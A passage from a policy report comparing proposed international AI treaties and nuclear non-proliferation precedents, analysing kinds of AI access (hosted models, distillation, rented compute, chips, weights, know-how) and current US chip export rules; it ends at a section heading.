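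The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Even a transfer between two parties would need the unanimous approval of an Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might leave the agreement. The commentary explains that chips typically last only a few years, whereas a factory could supply a state long after it had withdrawn. Nuclear exporters made the same distinction when they sold reactor fuel readily but hardly ever sold enrichment plants. A party's right to buy chips would not guarantee it a supply, because the Council could limit annual world production.

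Parties could also keep running existing models. They could still research particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as the work did not advance general AI capabilities. The agreement's technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes like self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These provisions serve much the same purpose as the first paragraph of Article IV.

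The articles contain nothing like Article IV's second paragraph, and they do not oblige any party to supply models, chips or money to another. Under Article XIII, which covers the testing of new models, parties can access models they did not train only if the owner grants it. The preamble describes the parties as "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI while avoiding its dangers.

MIRI modelled its preamble on the NPT's, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. A version of MIRI's text on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies highlights this principle in a note. The NPT also has an article devoted to the principle, but MIRI's text does not. Elsewhere in their report, Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to join. They also mention pooled resources that would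 spare countries the cost of fully independent programmes, but the articles include neither idea.

#### Equal limits, unequal control

The NPT has two classes of member, and this is the inequality that non-nuclear-weapon states have resented most. MIRI's draft treaty avoids it by applying the same training limits to everyone. A government would find it easier to give up frontier development if the United States and China were giving it up too.

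The draft creates a different inequality, in who runs the agreement. The Executive Council would initially include only the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, anywhere in the world. A government in Africa or South America might therefore need both countries' permission to train a medium-sized model in its own language. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where power lies, and the Council could admit other members later. Council members would also fund the regular budget, so poorer parties would owe nothing for inspections.

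The limits would also preserve the lead of those already ahead. American and Chinese companies could keep running and selling the models they had trained before the agreement, including some far larger than anyone could train afterwards. A state without such a model could not build one or demand access to one. It would depend on the market for access, as most buyers of reactor fuel do for their supply.

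States that stayed outside the treaty might still get some of its benefits. According to the commentary, the ban on selling them chips would not by itself stop them from renting chips remotely in a party's monitored data centre, but parties could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using models online. Unless they did, the draft would share a weakness with the NPT, whose members have often traded with outsiders on terms similar to those they offer each other.

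#### Breach and withdrawal

A party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence, including in states that had not joined.

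MIRI's draft treaty would be much harder to leave than the NPT, which requires three months' notice and does not itself make the departing state return any technology. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the state would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approved, or permanently disable them.

### Offers aimed at states without a frontier industry

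Most governments have no frontier programme to give up. Scholefield and colleagues list the sharing of AI resources as a possible incentive for these states. They also report a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that leading states might favour such sharing because it could increase their share of the world market. A supplier with that motive would probably rather subsidise the use of its own companies' models than give cash, which a recipient could spend on a competitor's models.

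Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) from the perspective of states that would receive access to AI. Gomes reports that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres offering chips used for AI. Gomes also discusses an earlier description of the NPT as a "conditional access regime".

Gomes proposes a milder condition for AI than the NPT's. States would adopt chips that record how they are used and let others verify the record. At first, large training runs would have to leave a signed record, the most capable models could run only on approved installations, and chips would have to report at regular intervals. None of these rules would limit what a state may train.

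Under Gomes's proposal, poorer states would receive subsidised chips through pilot programmes in areas such as health, farming and education. They would also get help building national institutions that could test models and check the records. Development banks, bilateral agreements or a dedicated fund could pay for the pilots, but the proposal does not require funding from any of them.

Gomes would have regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur verify compliance and handle disputes. That would avoid developing countries' complaint about the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Penalties would rise in steps. A chip that missed a report would lose some capability without shutting down. A state that kept breaking the rules could have its certification suspended, and serious or repeated violations could lead to export controls and loss of access to shared computing power.

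Several other writers would replace national frontier projects with a joint one. Under Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop all models above 10^23 FLOP, up to a limit that nobody could exceed. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a multinational consortium for models above 10^24 FLOP. Under these proposals, states would give up frontier development of their own, and Scholefield and colleagues count the chance to pool resources and talent among the reasons to sign. A small member's gains would depend on its rights to use the results. A share in a joint project does not necessarily secure supply, as Iran found with Eurodif.

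Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with no exception for a joint laboratory. Public safety institutes would audit all models above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause development of any that posed an unacceptable risk. A state that accepted the audits could continue frontier development, as it could under Chips for Peace.

Some offers ask for no restraint. Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the AI summit in France, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. As Belfield describes them, neither was a reward for giving anything up. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal was similar in this respect. A more recent plan uses the language of exchange. Gomes cites Robinson's 2025 proposal for a "Grand Bargain" on AI, with an agency convened by the United Nations and talks between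 the United States and China to establish it by 2028.

### Which proposals oblige anyone to supply?

Only Chips for Peace proposes a binding duty to share, and O'Keefe describes it in an essay, not a draft treaty clause. In MIRI's draft, access to benefits is an aspiration in the preamble. Belfield makes promoting access one of the agency's tasks but does not require any state to provide it. Gomes recommends funding without requiring anyone to pay. The scheme of Trager and others, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, uses access to trade as an incentive but does not promise supply.

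An access guarantee would need both a duty to assist other states and a commitment to give up frontier development, but these appear in different proposals. O'Keefe's proposal would oblige rich states to contribute but let recipients develop frontier AI under regulation. Under MIRI's proposal, every party would give up frontier development, but no one would have to supply those that fall behind.

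Combining them might make the supplier's promise easier to define. If nobody could train beyond a fixed limit, a supplier could promise access to specific existing models and keep that promise for years. While the frontier keeps moving, a supplier that promises frontier access is committing to provide models that do not exist yet, at an unknown price.

| Proposal | What the recipient gets | What it gives up | Who decides eligibility | What happens on breach | Duty to supply |
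|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Choice of subsidised models, tailoring, reserved inference, capacity-building or cash | Unregulated frontier development; some trade with non-members | Members, using common standards, inspections and peer review | Possible expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software | Binding, but with no amount set |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Permission to import advanced chips; possible help from the agency | Unregulated frontier development | The agency assesses; exporting states act on its findings | Loss of chip imports until the state complies | None; the agency promotes access |
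| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and others) | Trade in AI products with certified states | Unlicensed training above 10^24 FLOP; free trade with uncertified states | An International AI Organisation | Trade restrictions if certification is lost | None described |
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Right to hold and buy AI chips under supervision | All training above 10^24 FLOP, as for every party | Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions; force as a last resort | None; access is an aim in the preamble |
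| Governed chips (Gomes) | Subsidised chips and help with building institutions | Unmonitored use of the chips; no limit on training at first | Regional bodies verify compliance | Remedial steps, then suspension, then loss of shared compute | None; funding is a recommendation |

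## What kinds of AI access can be shared, and what could a recipient do with each?

AI treaty proposals offer states access, compute or technical help, but each of those terms covers very different things. Access, for example, could mean a login to a medical chatbot or a copy of the model behind it, and only the copy would still work after the supplier ended the arrangement.

### Resources, access and proceeds

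*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts what a country with advanced AI could share into three groups. Development resources are compute, skilled people, data and information about how to train models. Access to AI systems covers finished applications, hosted models and models whose weights anyone can download. Financial proceeds, such as a share of AI companies' profits, could pay for the other two but would not directly give a recipient any AI.

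This typology follows the stages of producing and selling AI. For a bargain like Article IV's, it also matters what the recipient keeps once the supplier stops co-operating. Ranked that way, from least to most, the kinds of access look roughly like this:

| Kind of access | What remains after a cut-off | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Finished applications | Past results | Deliveries of medical isotopes |
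| Hosted models | Saved answers, which can help train another model | Electricity from a neighbour's nuclear power station |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's computers | The recipient's own training data | Fuel made to order for one reactor |
| Rented compute | Anything the recipient has downloaded, including weights | Enrichment bought from a foreign plant |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Working chips, for some years | Centrifuges under inspection |
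| Weights | A working model | Centrifuge designs |
| Training know-how | Skilled people, who can teach others | Training for nuclear scientists |

Within each kind, the supplier can adjust the terms. It can offer its newest model or one a few generations old, and the model can be general or built for a narrow use such as healthcare. It can monitor requests as they arrive, audit them occasionally, or rarely check them. It can keep or give up the power to cut off access. It can also slow the model down or limit how many copies run at once. A government limited to 100 copies at half speed gets a twentieth of the work it would get from 1,000 copies of the same model at full speed. If a treaty specified only the model, the supplier could reduce speed and copies this much without violating it.

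Writers who see AI sharing as a tool of foreign policy also distinguish sharing benefits from sharing power. Monitored use of a model is a benefit because it makes the recipient better off without much changing its strength relative to the supplier. Unmonitored use of the supplier's best model would change the balance between them, as would a real say in how the supplier develops and uses the model. The boundary is blurry because enough money or computing also gives the recipient power.

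The distinction affects what a supplier can ask for in return. A state with no frontier programme might agree not to start one in exchange for subsidised use of a model. A state that already had a serious programme would probably want something that left it stronger.

### Applications and hosted models

A finished application does one job, such as reading chest X-rays or advising farmers on crop disease. The recipient needs little expertise to use it, and the provider can easily see how much people use it and for what. If the provider withdraws it, a hospital keeps its past results but loses the tool. Hospitals that import medical isotopes depend on their suppliers in a similar way, because many isotopes decay within days and can't be stockpiled for long. Unlike with isotopes, the provider can also change how an application behaves overnight, and the application may send patients' data abroad.

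A hosted model is more flexible, because local companies and ministries can build their own applications on it, such as tools to translate documents, write software or answer questions about benefits. The provider can log requests, block some of them and suspend accounts. Recipients may dislike the logging, because it could let a foreign company read what their ministries are working on.

The closest nuclear counterpart to a hosted model is electricity from a nuclear power station across the border. Both serve almost any purpose, and the supplier can meter them and switch them off. The electricity supplier cannot see what people do with the power, though, whereas the model's provider sees their requests. Users also keep the model's answers, while electricity is used up.

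For the poorest recipients, cost and internet access may matter more than the terms. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month in January 2025, cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's population had no reliable internet access. An access guarantee for these countries would have to include subsidies, and probably pay for cables and phone masts too.

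### Training a model on another model's answers

A user can save a hosted model's answers and use them to help train a different model, which AI developers call distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 technique in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible outputs. The term now usually means training on text written by a stronger model, which requires only ordinary access to that model.

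A developer writes thousands of questions in the area it wants to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the provider shows it. It then discards the poor answers and fine-tunes its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and train the student to produce answers that score well.

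AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how, in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each answer took one query, and the researchers could reuse it as often as they liked.

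How much the student model learns depends heavily on what it could already do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports tests on a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. On school-level word problems, the model scored under 1 per cent before training, 3 per cent after training on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on reasoning from three commercial models. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the corresponding scores were 1, 11 and 12 to 16 per cent. The starting scores are so low that the model probably failed partly by giving answers in the wrong form, so some of the improvement may not be in mathematical skill.

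*DistillGuard* (2026) found no such improvement in a student that was already capable. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 68.4 per cent on a mathematics test before training on a larger model's output and 67.8 per cent afterwards. The larger model came from the same family, so its output may have added little. When the researchers removed the reasoning from that output and trained the student on answers alone, its score fell to 31.4 per cent. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore makes its output much less useful for training a student, although *The Distillation Game* found that even summaries of the reasoning helped somewhat.

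*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student model can match its teacher on the main test and still lack abilities that the test does not measure.

The dispute over how much distillation matters at the frontier is mostly about China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It says their progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

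An American official cited by AsiaOne said that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that a stronger model's output is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese companies would not slow down massively without it.

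Distillation appears to add to ordinary training rather than replace it. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 32 billion tokens. Dennis and colleagues report that some of the largest training datasets contain more than 15 trillion, so the exchanges would be about 0.2 per cent of such a dataset. They could still have a large effect, because a developer can aim them at the skills its model lacks. But the developer needs a good model to start with and the compute to train it further.

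A recipient of hosted access could therefore use distillation to close part of the gap with its supplier in the skills it chose, and it would keep those gains if the supplier later cut off access. Distillation is much less likely to take the recipient past the frontier, because the recipient would be learning from a model its supplier already had. The nearest nuclear parallel is the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, which is also a useful by-product of permitted use, although a supplier can take back spent fuel and cannot take back model outputs that the recipient has saved.

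Anthropic looks for distillation by watching for very large numbers of similar, narrowly focused requests from co-ordinated accounts. Distillation would probably be harder to detect under an access guarantee. A government with a million civil servants using a model would have a legitimate reason to send huge numbers of similar requests, and its researchers could hide distillation requests among them. A cap on the number of requests would limit distillation, but it would also limit the public services that use the model.

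### Fine-tuning and rented compute

A recipient can fine-tune a model on the provider's computers by sending examples, which the provider uses to adjust a copy of the model that it continues to host. This helps most where the original model is weak. Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models work best for English speakers, and that local developers know more about local languages, diseases and farming.

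When a recipient fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider can check the training examples and test the resulting model before anyone uses it. If the provider cuts off access, the recipient loses the model but keeps its examples, which it could use to fine-tune a different one. A company that makes fuel for a particular foreign reactor also tailors its product to a customer, but that customer can store spare fuel and keep the reactor running for a while after deliveries stop, while the recipient of a hosted model has no reserve to draw on.

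Rented compute gives the recipient much more freedom to choose what to run. The recipient could run an open model, analyse weather data or train a model of its own. The main attraction for the supplier is that it can grant, adjust or withdraw access as circumstances change. But it cannot take back what the recipient has already downloaded, such as the weights of a model trained on the rented chips.

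Cloud computing can reasonably be compared to the Russian centre at Angarsk, where foreign shareholders can buy enrichment services without seeing the technology. Enrichment plants and cloud companies both sell an amount of work, measured in separative work units or in FLOP. But the plant's operator decides how far to enrich the uranium and can measure the result. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but it may not know what they are computing. It can find out more if it rents out only ready-made tools for particular tasks, rather than direct use of the hardware.

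Governments have begun to regulate remote use as they do exports. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that administers export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries (BIS, 2026). It applies to data centres that serve companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation.

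An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 of those units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would take 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The American threshold limits how much computing a customer has at one time, so a customer could stay under it and still exceed a treaty's limit on total training computation by running a small cluster for long enough.

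### Chips on the recipient's soil

A recipient that owns its chips can do everything it could do with rented ones, and no foreign company can read its data or switch off its service. The supplier can still refuse to sell replacements, spare parts or software updates. But the existing chips would keep working for some years, and a recipient that knew it was cut off would have less reason to keep to the limits.

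The nearest nuclear counterpart to AI chips is a centrifuge plant, because the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but they cannot take a sample from a chip that shows what it computed last month. Chips also become obsolete much faster. A twenty-year-old centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a bomb, while twenty-year-old chips would be useless for frontier development.

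Chips supplied for inference give the recipient a latent capability to train. Suppose that a supplier delivers 10,000 chips so that a country can run models for its hospitals and schools. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, which is 40 per cent of the full speed that MIRI assumes for an H100, since chips in a large training run spend some of their time waiting for data. The time needed for a training run is:

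Time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

| Size of training run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (needs no approval under MIRI's draft) | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's ceiling) | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
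| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days |

The recipient could thus use the shipment to exceed MIRI's ceiling within three days of deciding to. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which these chips could match in 12 days. Under a treaty with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same shipment would be much less worrying, because the recipient would need most of a year to reach that limit. A supplier therefore cannot determine how many chips are safe to provide until the treaty has set a limit.

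The calculation leaves out several obstacles that would lengthen the recipient's breakout time. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and a data centre built for inference may lack fast enough links between them. A developer also needs a large, carefully selected dataset, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together and notice when training is going wrong. Better training methods, however, would shorten the breakout time.

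It also leaves out the risk of getting caught. If a recipient used all 10,000 chips for training, its hospitals and schools would lose their service, and people would notice long before 289 days had passed. A three-day run would be easier to explain as maintenance. The recipient could also train more slowly, using only the chips that were idle at night.

A large hidden data centre would be easier to find than a small one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI combined satellite images with permits and company documents, and located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites and could link most of the other chips to an owner, but hundreds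 of thousands, possibly millions, had no known owner.

This helps explain why MIRI's draft treaty bans clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed above. A recipient would have to hide many such clusters and run them together over slow connections.

### Could suppliers limit what the chips do?

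A supplier could try to keep the chips in one place, slow the links between them, or permit only inference. As of 2026, location checks are the closest of these controls to widespread use, while reliably distinguishing inference from training still requires on-site inspectors.

The most promising way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

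Chip tracking already works in demonstrations on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary that favours requiring it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, told Congress in March 2026 that tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises his account, which MIT Technology Review first reported. Nvidia has not confirmed this in writing, but since December 2025 it has offered a tool that monitors chips across a customer's data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

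The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It concludes that timed messages, backed by physical inspections, are the most robust way to check a chip's location, and would be expensive but feasible. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. The paper also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

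The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some check on advanced chips sold abroad. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The version that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The checks it allows include timed messages and periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

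Even a perfect location check would do little to enforce an access guarantee. It would show that the 10,000 chips were still in the recipient's data centre, but not whether they were running a hospital's model or training a new one.

Limits on networking are meant to make training harder without interfering with inference. Answering a user's question usually takes only a few chips, whereas the thousands of chips in a training run must constantly share results. If the manufacturer allowed fast communication only within small groups of chips, large training runs would slow down but inference would suffer little. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a limit.

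Manufacturers know how to slow these links, but a modest limit does little to prevent training. After American export rules restricted fast chips in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model, and wrote software that made better use of the slow connections. A much stricter limit would hinder training more, but it would also make the largest models harder to run, because each copy has to be spread over many chips. Researchers are also developing training methods in which groups of chips communicate less often.

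A rule that permits only inference would be the most useful to a supplier but is the hardest to enforce. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, while the parties developed tamper-resistant controls built into the chips. In the meantime, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors would need cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and the ability to rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They consider such a system technically sufficient, partly because inspectors who were still unsure could have the building's power switched off, but they leave political objections out of their analysis. A host government can expel the foreigners and keep the equipment, as Kissinger said of shared nuclear plants.

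The rule would also be hard to define. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the better ones. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. A recipient could run the attempts on its inference-only chips and do the rest of the training elsewhere. It could also use the chips to generate training data for another model.

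Some proposals would instead have chips stop working unless the supplier keeps renewing a digital licence. Three of the eight proposals include a version of this that works without an internet connection. Such licences would make chips held abroad almost as revocable as rented ones. A recipient would have good reason to refuse them, since the main advantage of owning chips is independence from the supplier.

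### Weights

A recipient with a model's weights can run the model on its own chips, adapt it to local needs, and keep its data at home. It pays no fee per use, but it needs enough chips to run the model. India's national AI programme builds applications on open models partly for these reasons.

A supplier that hands over a model's weights gives up nearly all control of the model. It cannot see how the recipient uses the model, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. If relations break down, the recipient keeps a working model and loses only future versions.

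The nearest nuclear counterpart to a model's weights is the set of centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took to Pakistan. Both are information, so a thief or a recipient can copy them, and the owner cannot get the copies back. Pakistan still needed years of engineering and parts from abroad to use Khan's designs, whereas a recipient with suitable chips could run a model's weights on the day they arrived.

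A recipient with the weights could also train the model further instead of starting from scratch. The 10,000 chips in the example would reach 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's lower limit for further training of existing models, in seven hours.

A promise to share model weights is useful only if the recipient could not get similar weights elsewhere. Developers already publish many models, and Dennis and colleagues judged in early 2025 that the best of these were fairly close to the best closed models. A supplier could offer more by sharing an unpublished model, but that is also the kind it would most want to protect. In January 2025 the United States created an export control category for unpublished weights, but it soon said that it would not enforce the rules, and it removed the category in November 2026.

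### Training know-how

People who know how to train and test AI models can adapt foreign ones, judge whether they are safe, and advise their own government on what to buy. A supplier could share this knowledge through university courses, research grants and exchanges, or by explaining how it trained a particular model. It can choose what to teach, for instance how to test models but not how to carry out a very large training run. But it has no practical way to monitor how people later use the knowledge, and cannot take it back.

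Dennis and colleagues cite the IAEA's technical co-operation as a precedent. A less reassuring precedent is Atoms for Peace, under which Indian scientists trained at American laboratories before India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The comparison with AI fails because the reactor physics those scientists learned in the 1950s was still correct in 1974, while the best methods for training AI models can change within a year or two. Companies also keep the newest methods secret, so a government could not easily promise to share them.

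The recipient may struggle to keep its experts at home. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite, and leading companies can pay top researchers more than $1 million a year. If graduates of the supplier's training programme leave, the supplier gets much of the benefit.

Know-how is also of limited use for frontier development without compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that many of the most notable innovations, including models that reason step by step, came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most chips. One likely reason is that researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. A country with excellent researchers and few chips could therefore do useful work on smaller models but would struggle to reach the frontier.

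Chips are likewise of limited use to a country without people who can run them, which Dennis and colleagues list as a weakness of sharing one resource at a time. A supplier worried about breakout therefore has reason to look at everything a recipient has. A government might import 10,000 chips for its health service, download an open model and send a team abroad to learn fine-tuning. Each step would look harmless, but together they would give the government most of what it would need to exceed, within a day, MIRI's limit on further training.

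## On what conditions do governments and companies already grant AI access abroad?

Access guarantees for AI exist so far only as proposals, but the United States, China and several companies already supply AI to other countries, usually with conditions. The American conditions have changed sharply since the start of 2025.

The disagreement behind those changes predates them. A December 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, based on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics, describes three possible American strategies. Supporters of control want to keep advanced chips and model weights within a small group of allies, partly because they think a race among three or four AI powers would be harder to manage than one between two. Supporters of diffusion want to sell widely before Chinese companies can offer an alternative. Supporters of leverage want to sell in return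 for political or technological concessions. An access guarantee is a form of leverage in which the concession is giving up frontier development.

### The American chip rule of January 2025

The Biden administration combined control and leverage in a regulation that it issued in its last days in office. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers and small orders. It divided destinations into three groups:

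| Destination | Advanced chips | Unpublished weights of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Approval expected, often without a licence | Available to companies based there |
| Most other countries | Approval expected up to a national limit, then refusal | Refusal expected |
| China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo | Refusal expected | Refusal expected |

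The national limit was 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 chips according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. A country could have up to twice as much if its government gave assurances to the United States, but the regulation did not specify what it would have to promise.

Companies could get much larger allowances by applying for approval as data-centre operators. These allowances did not count against the national limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An approved company from outside the partner group could have installed the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in one country in early 2025, and about 320,000 by 2027. The company's government first needed an arrangement with the US government, and the company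 could lose its approval if either government ended it.

Most of the conditions for approval concerned security and China. An operator could have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of certain restricted countries, and it had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips. It had to report its chips twice a year and open its records to American officials. Companies from outside the partner group had to show they could prove their chips had not left the country, for instance by timing messages to nearby servers. Rooms that housed the servers could have no windows.

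### A promise not to train frontier models

One condition came close to the exchange that AI treaty writers have in mind. Without American permission, an approved operator could not train a controlled model outside the partner countries or rent out computing for such training to customers based outside those countries. The ban also covered the operator's parent companies and subsidiaries. At first, "controlled" meant a model with unpublished weights trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

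An Emirati cloud company, for example, could have obtained hundreds of thousands of chips in return for not training frontier models at home. It could still have run existing models for its customers and fine-tuned a controlled model with up to 25 per cent of the computing used in its original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that limit is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times MIRI's ceiling for new training runs.

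The drafters also allowed for advances at the frontier by exempting any model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the most capable model whose weights were already public. The limit would therefore have risen, without renegotiation, as developers published the weights of better models. The drawback is that a single developer in any country could have raised it for everyone by publishing a very capable model.

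This arrangement was with companies, though, and a government that bought chips under an ordinary licence, within the national limit, did not have to make the same promise. A country could therefore have stayed within its limit and still trained a model of the controlled size, because 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The United States also offered only permission to buy the chips, with no help towards the cost.

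No company ever had to keep the promise, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason resembles the complaint non-nuclear-weapon states have made about the NPT, except that here the supplier made it on the recipients' behalf.

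Formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of new restrictions on remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also brings back some distinctions between countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they use the chips there themselves and report them. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules.

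These newer conditions restrict who uses the chips. A Brazilian company that obtains a licence cannot sell large amounts of computing to Chinese customers without further permission, but it does not have to forgo training its own frontier model.

### Export packages

After withdrawing the chip rule, the Trump administration moved towards promoting the spread of American AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), a package must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

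The notice requires companies to offer the full package in their proposal, name the target countries, explain who will build and run the data centres, list the federal support they want, and comply with American export and investment rules. The buyer's government does not have to renounce anything. The programme's political purpose is to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from American adversaries.

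The South China Morning Post reports that the leading members of each group of sellers must be incorporated in the United States and not be controlled by "countries of concern".

Federal support could include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, and feasibility studies. This is more concrete than the duty to help in Article IV, and for a poor country a cheap loan could matter more than a general right to buy. But companies apply for the support to win sales, and a foreign government has no claim to it. *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, lists the other benefits that selected exporters receive, including introductions to foreign officials and a faster review of export licences.

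Companies have had little time to deliver anything under the programme. The Commerce Department invited proposals on 1 April 2026, with a deadline of 30 June, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). By mid-November the department had chosen the first 33 packages, the Chinese newswire 财联社 reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Applications for support with particular foreign deals opened on 30 November.

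Some critics want Washington to ask for more in return. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft and not simply approve sales that companies would make anyway. They are arguing for leverage, which a government could use to seek many things besides restraint in AI development.

### Chips for the Gulf

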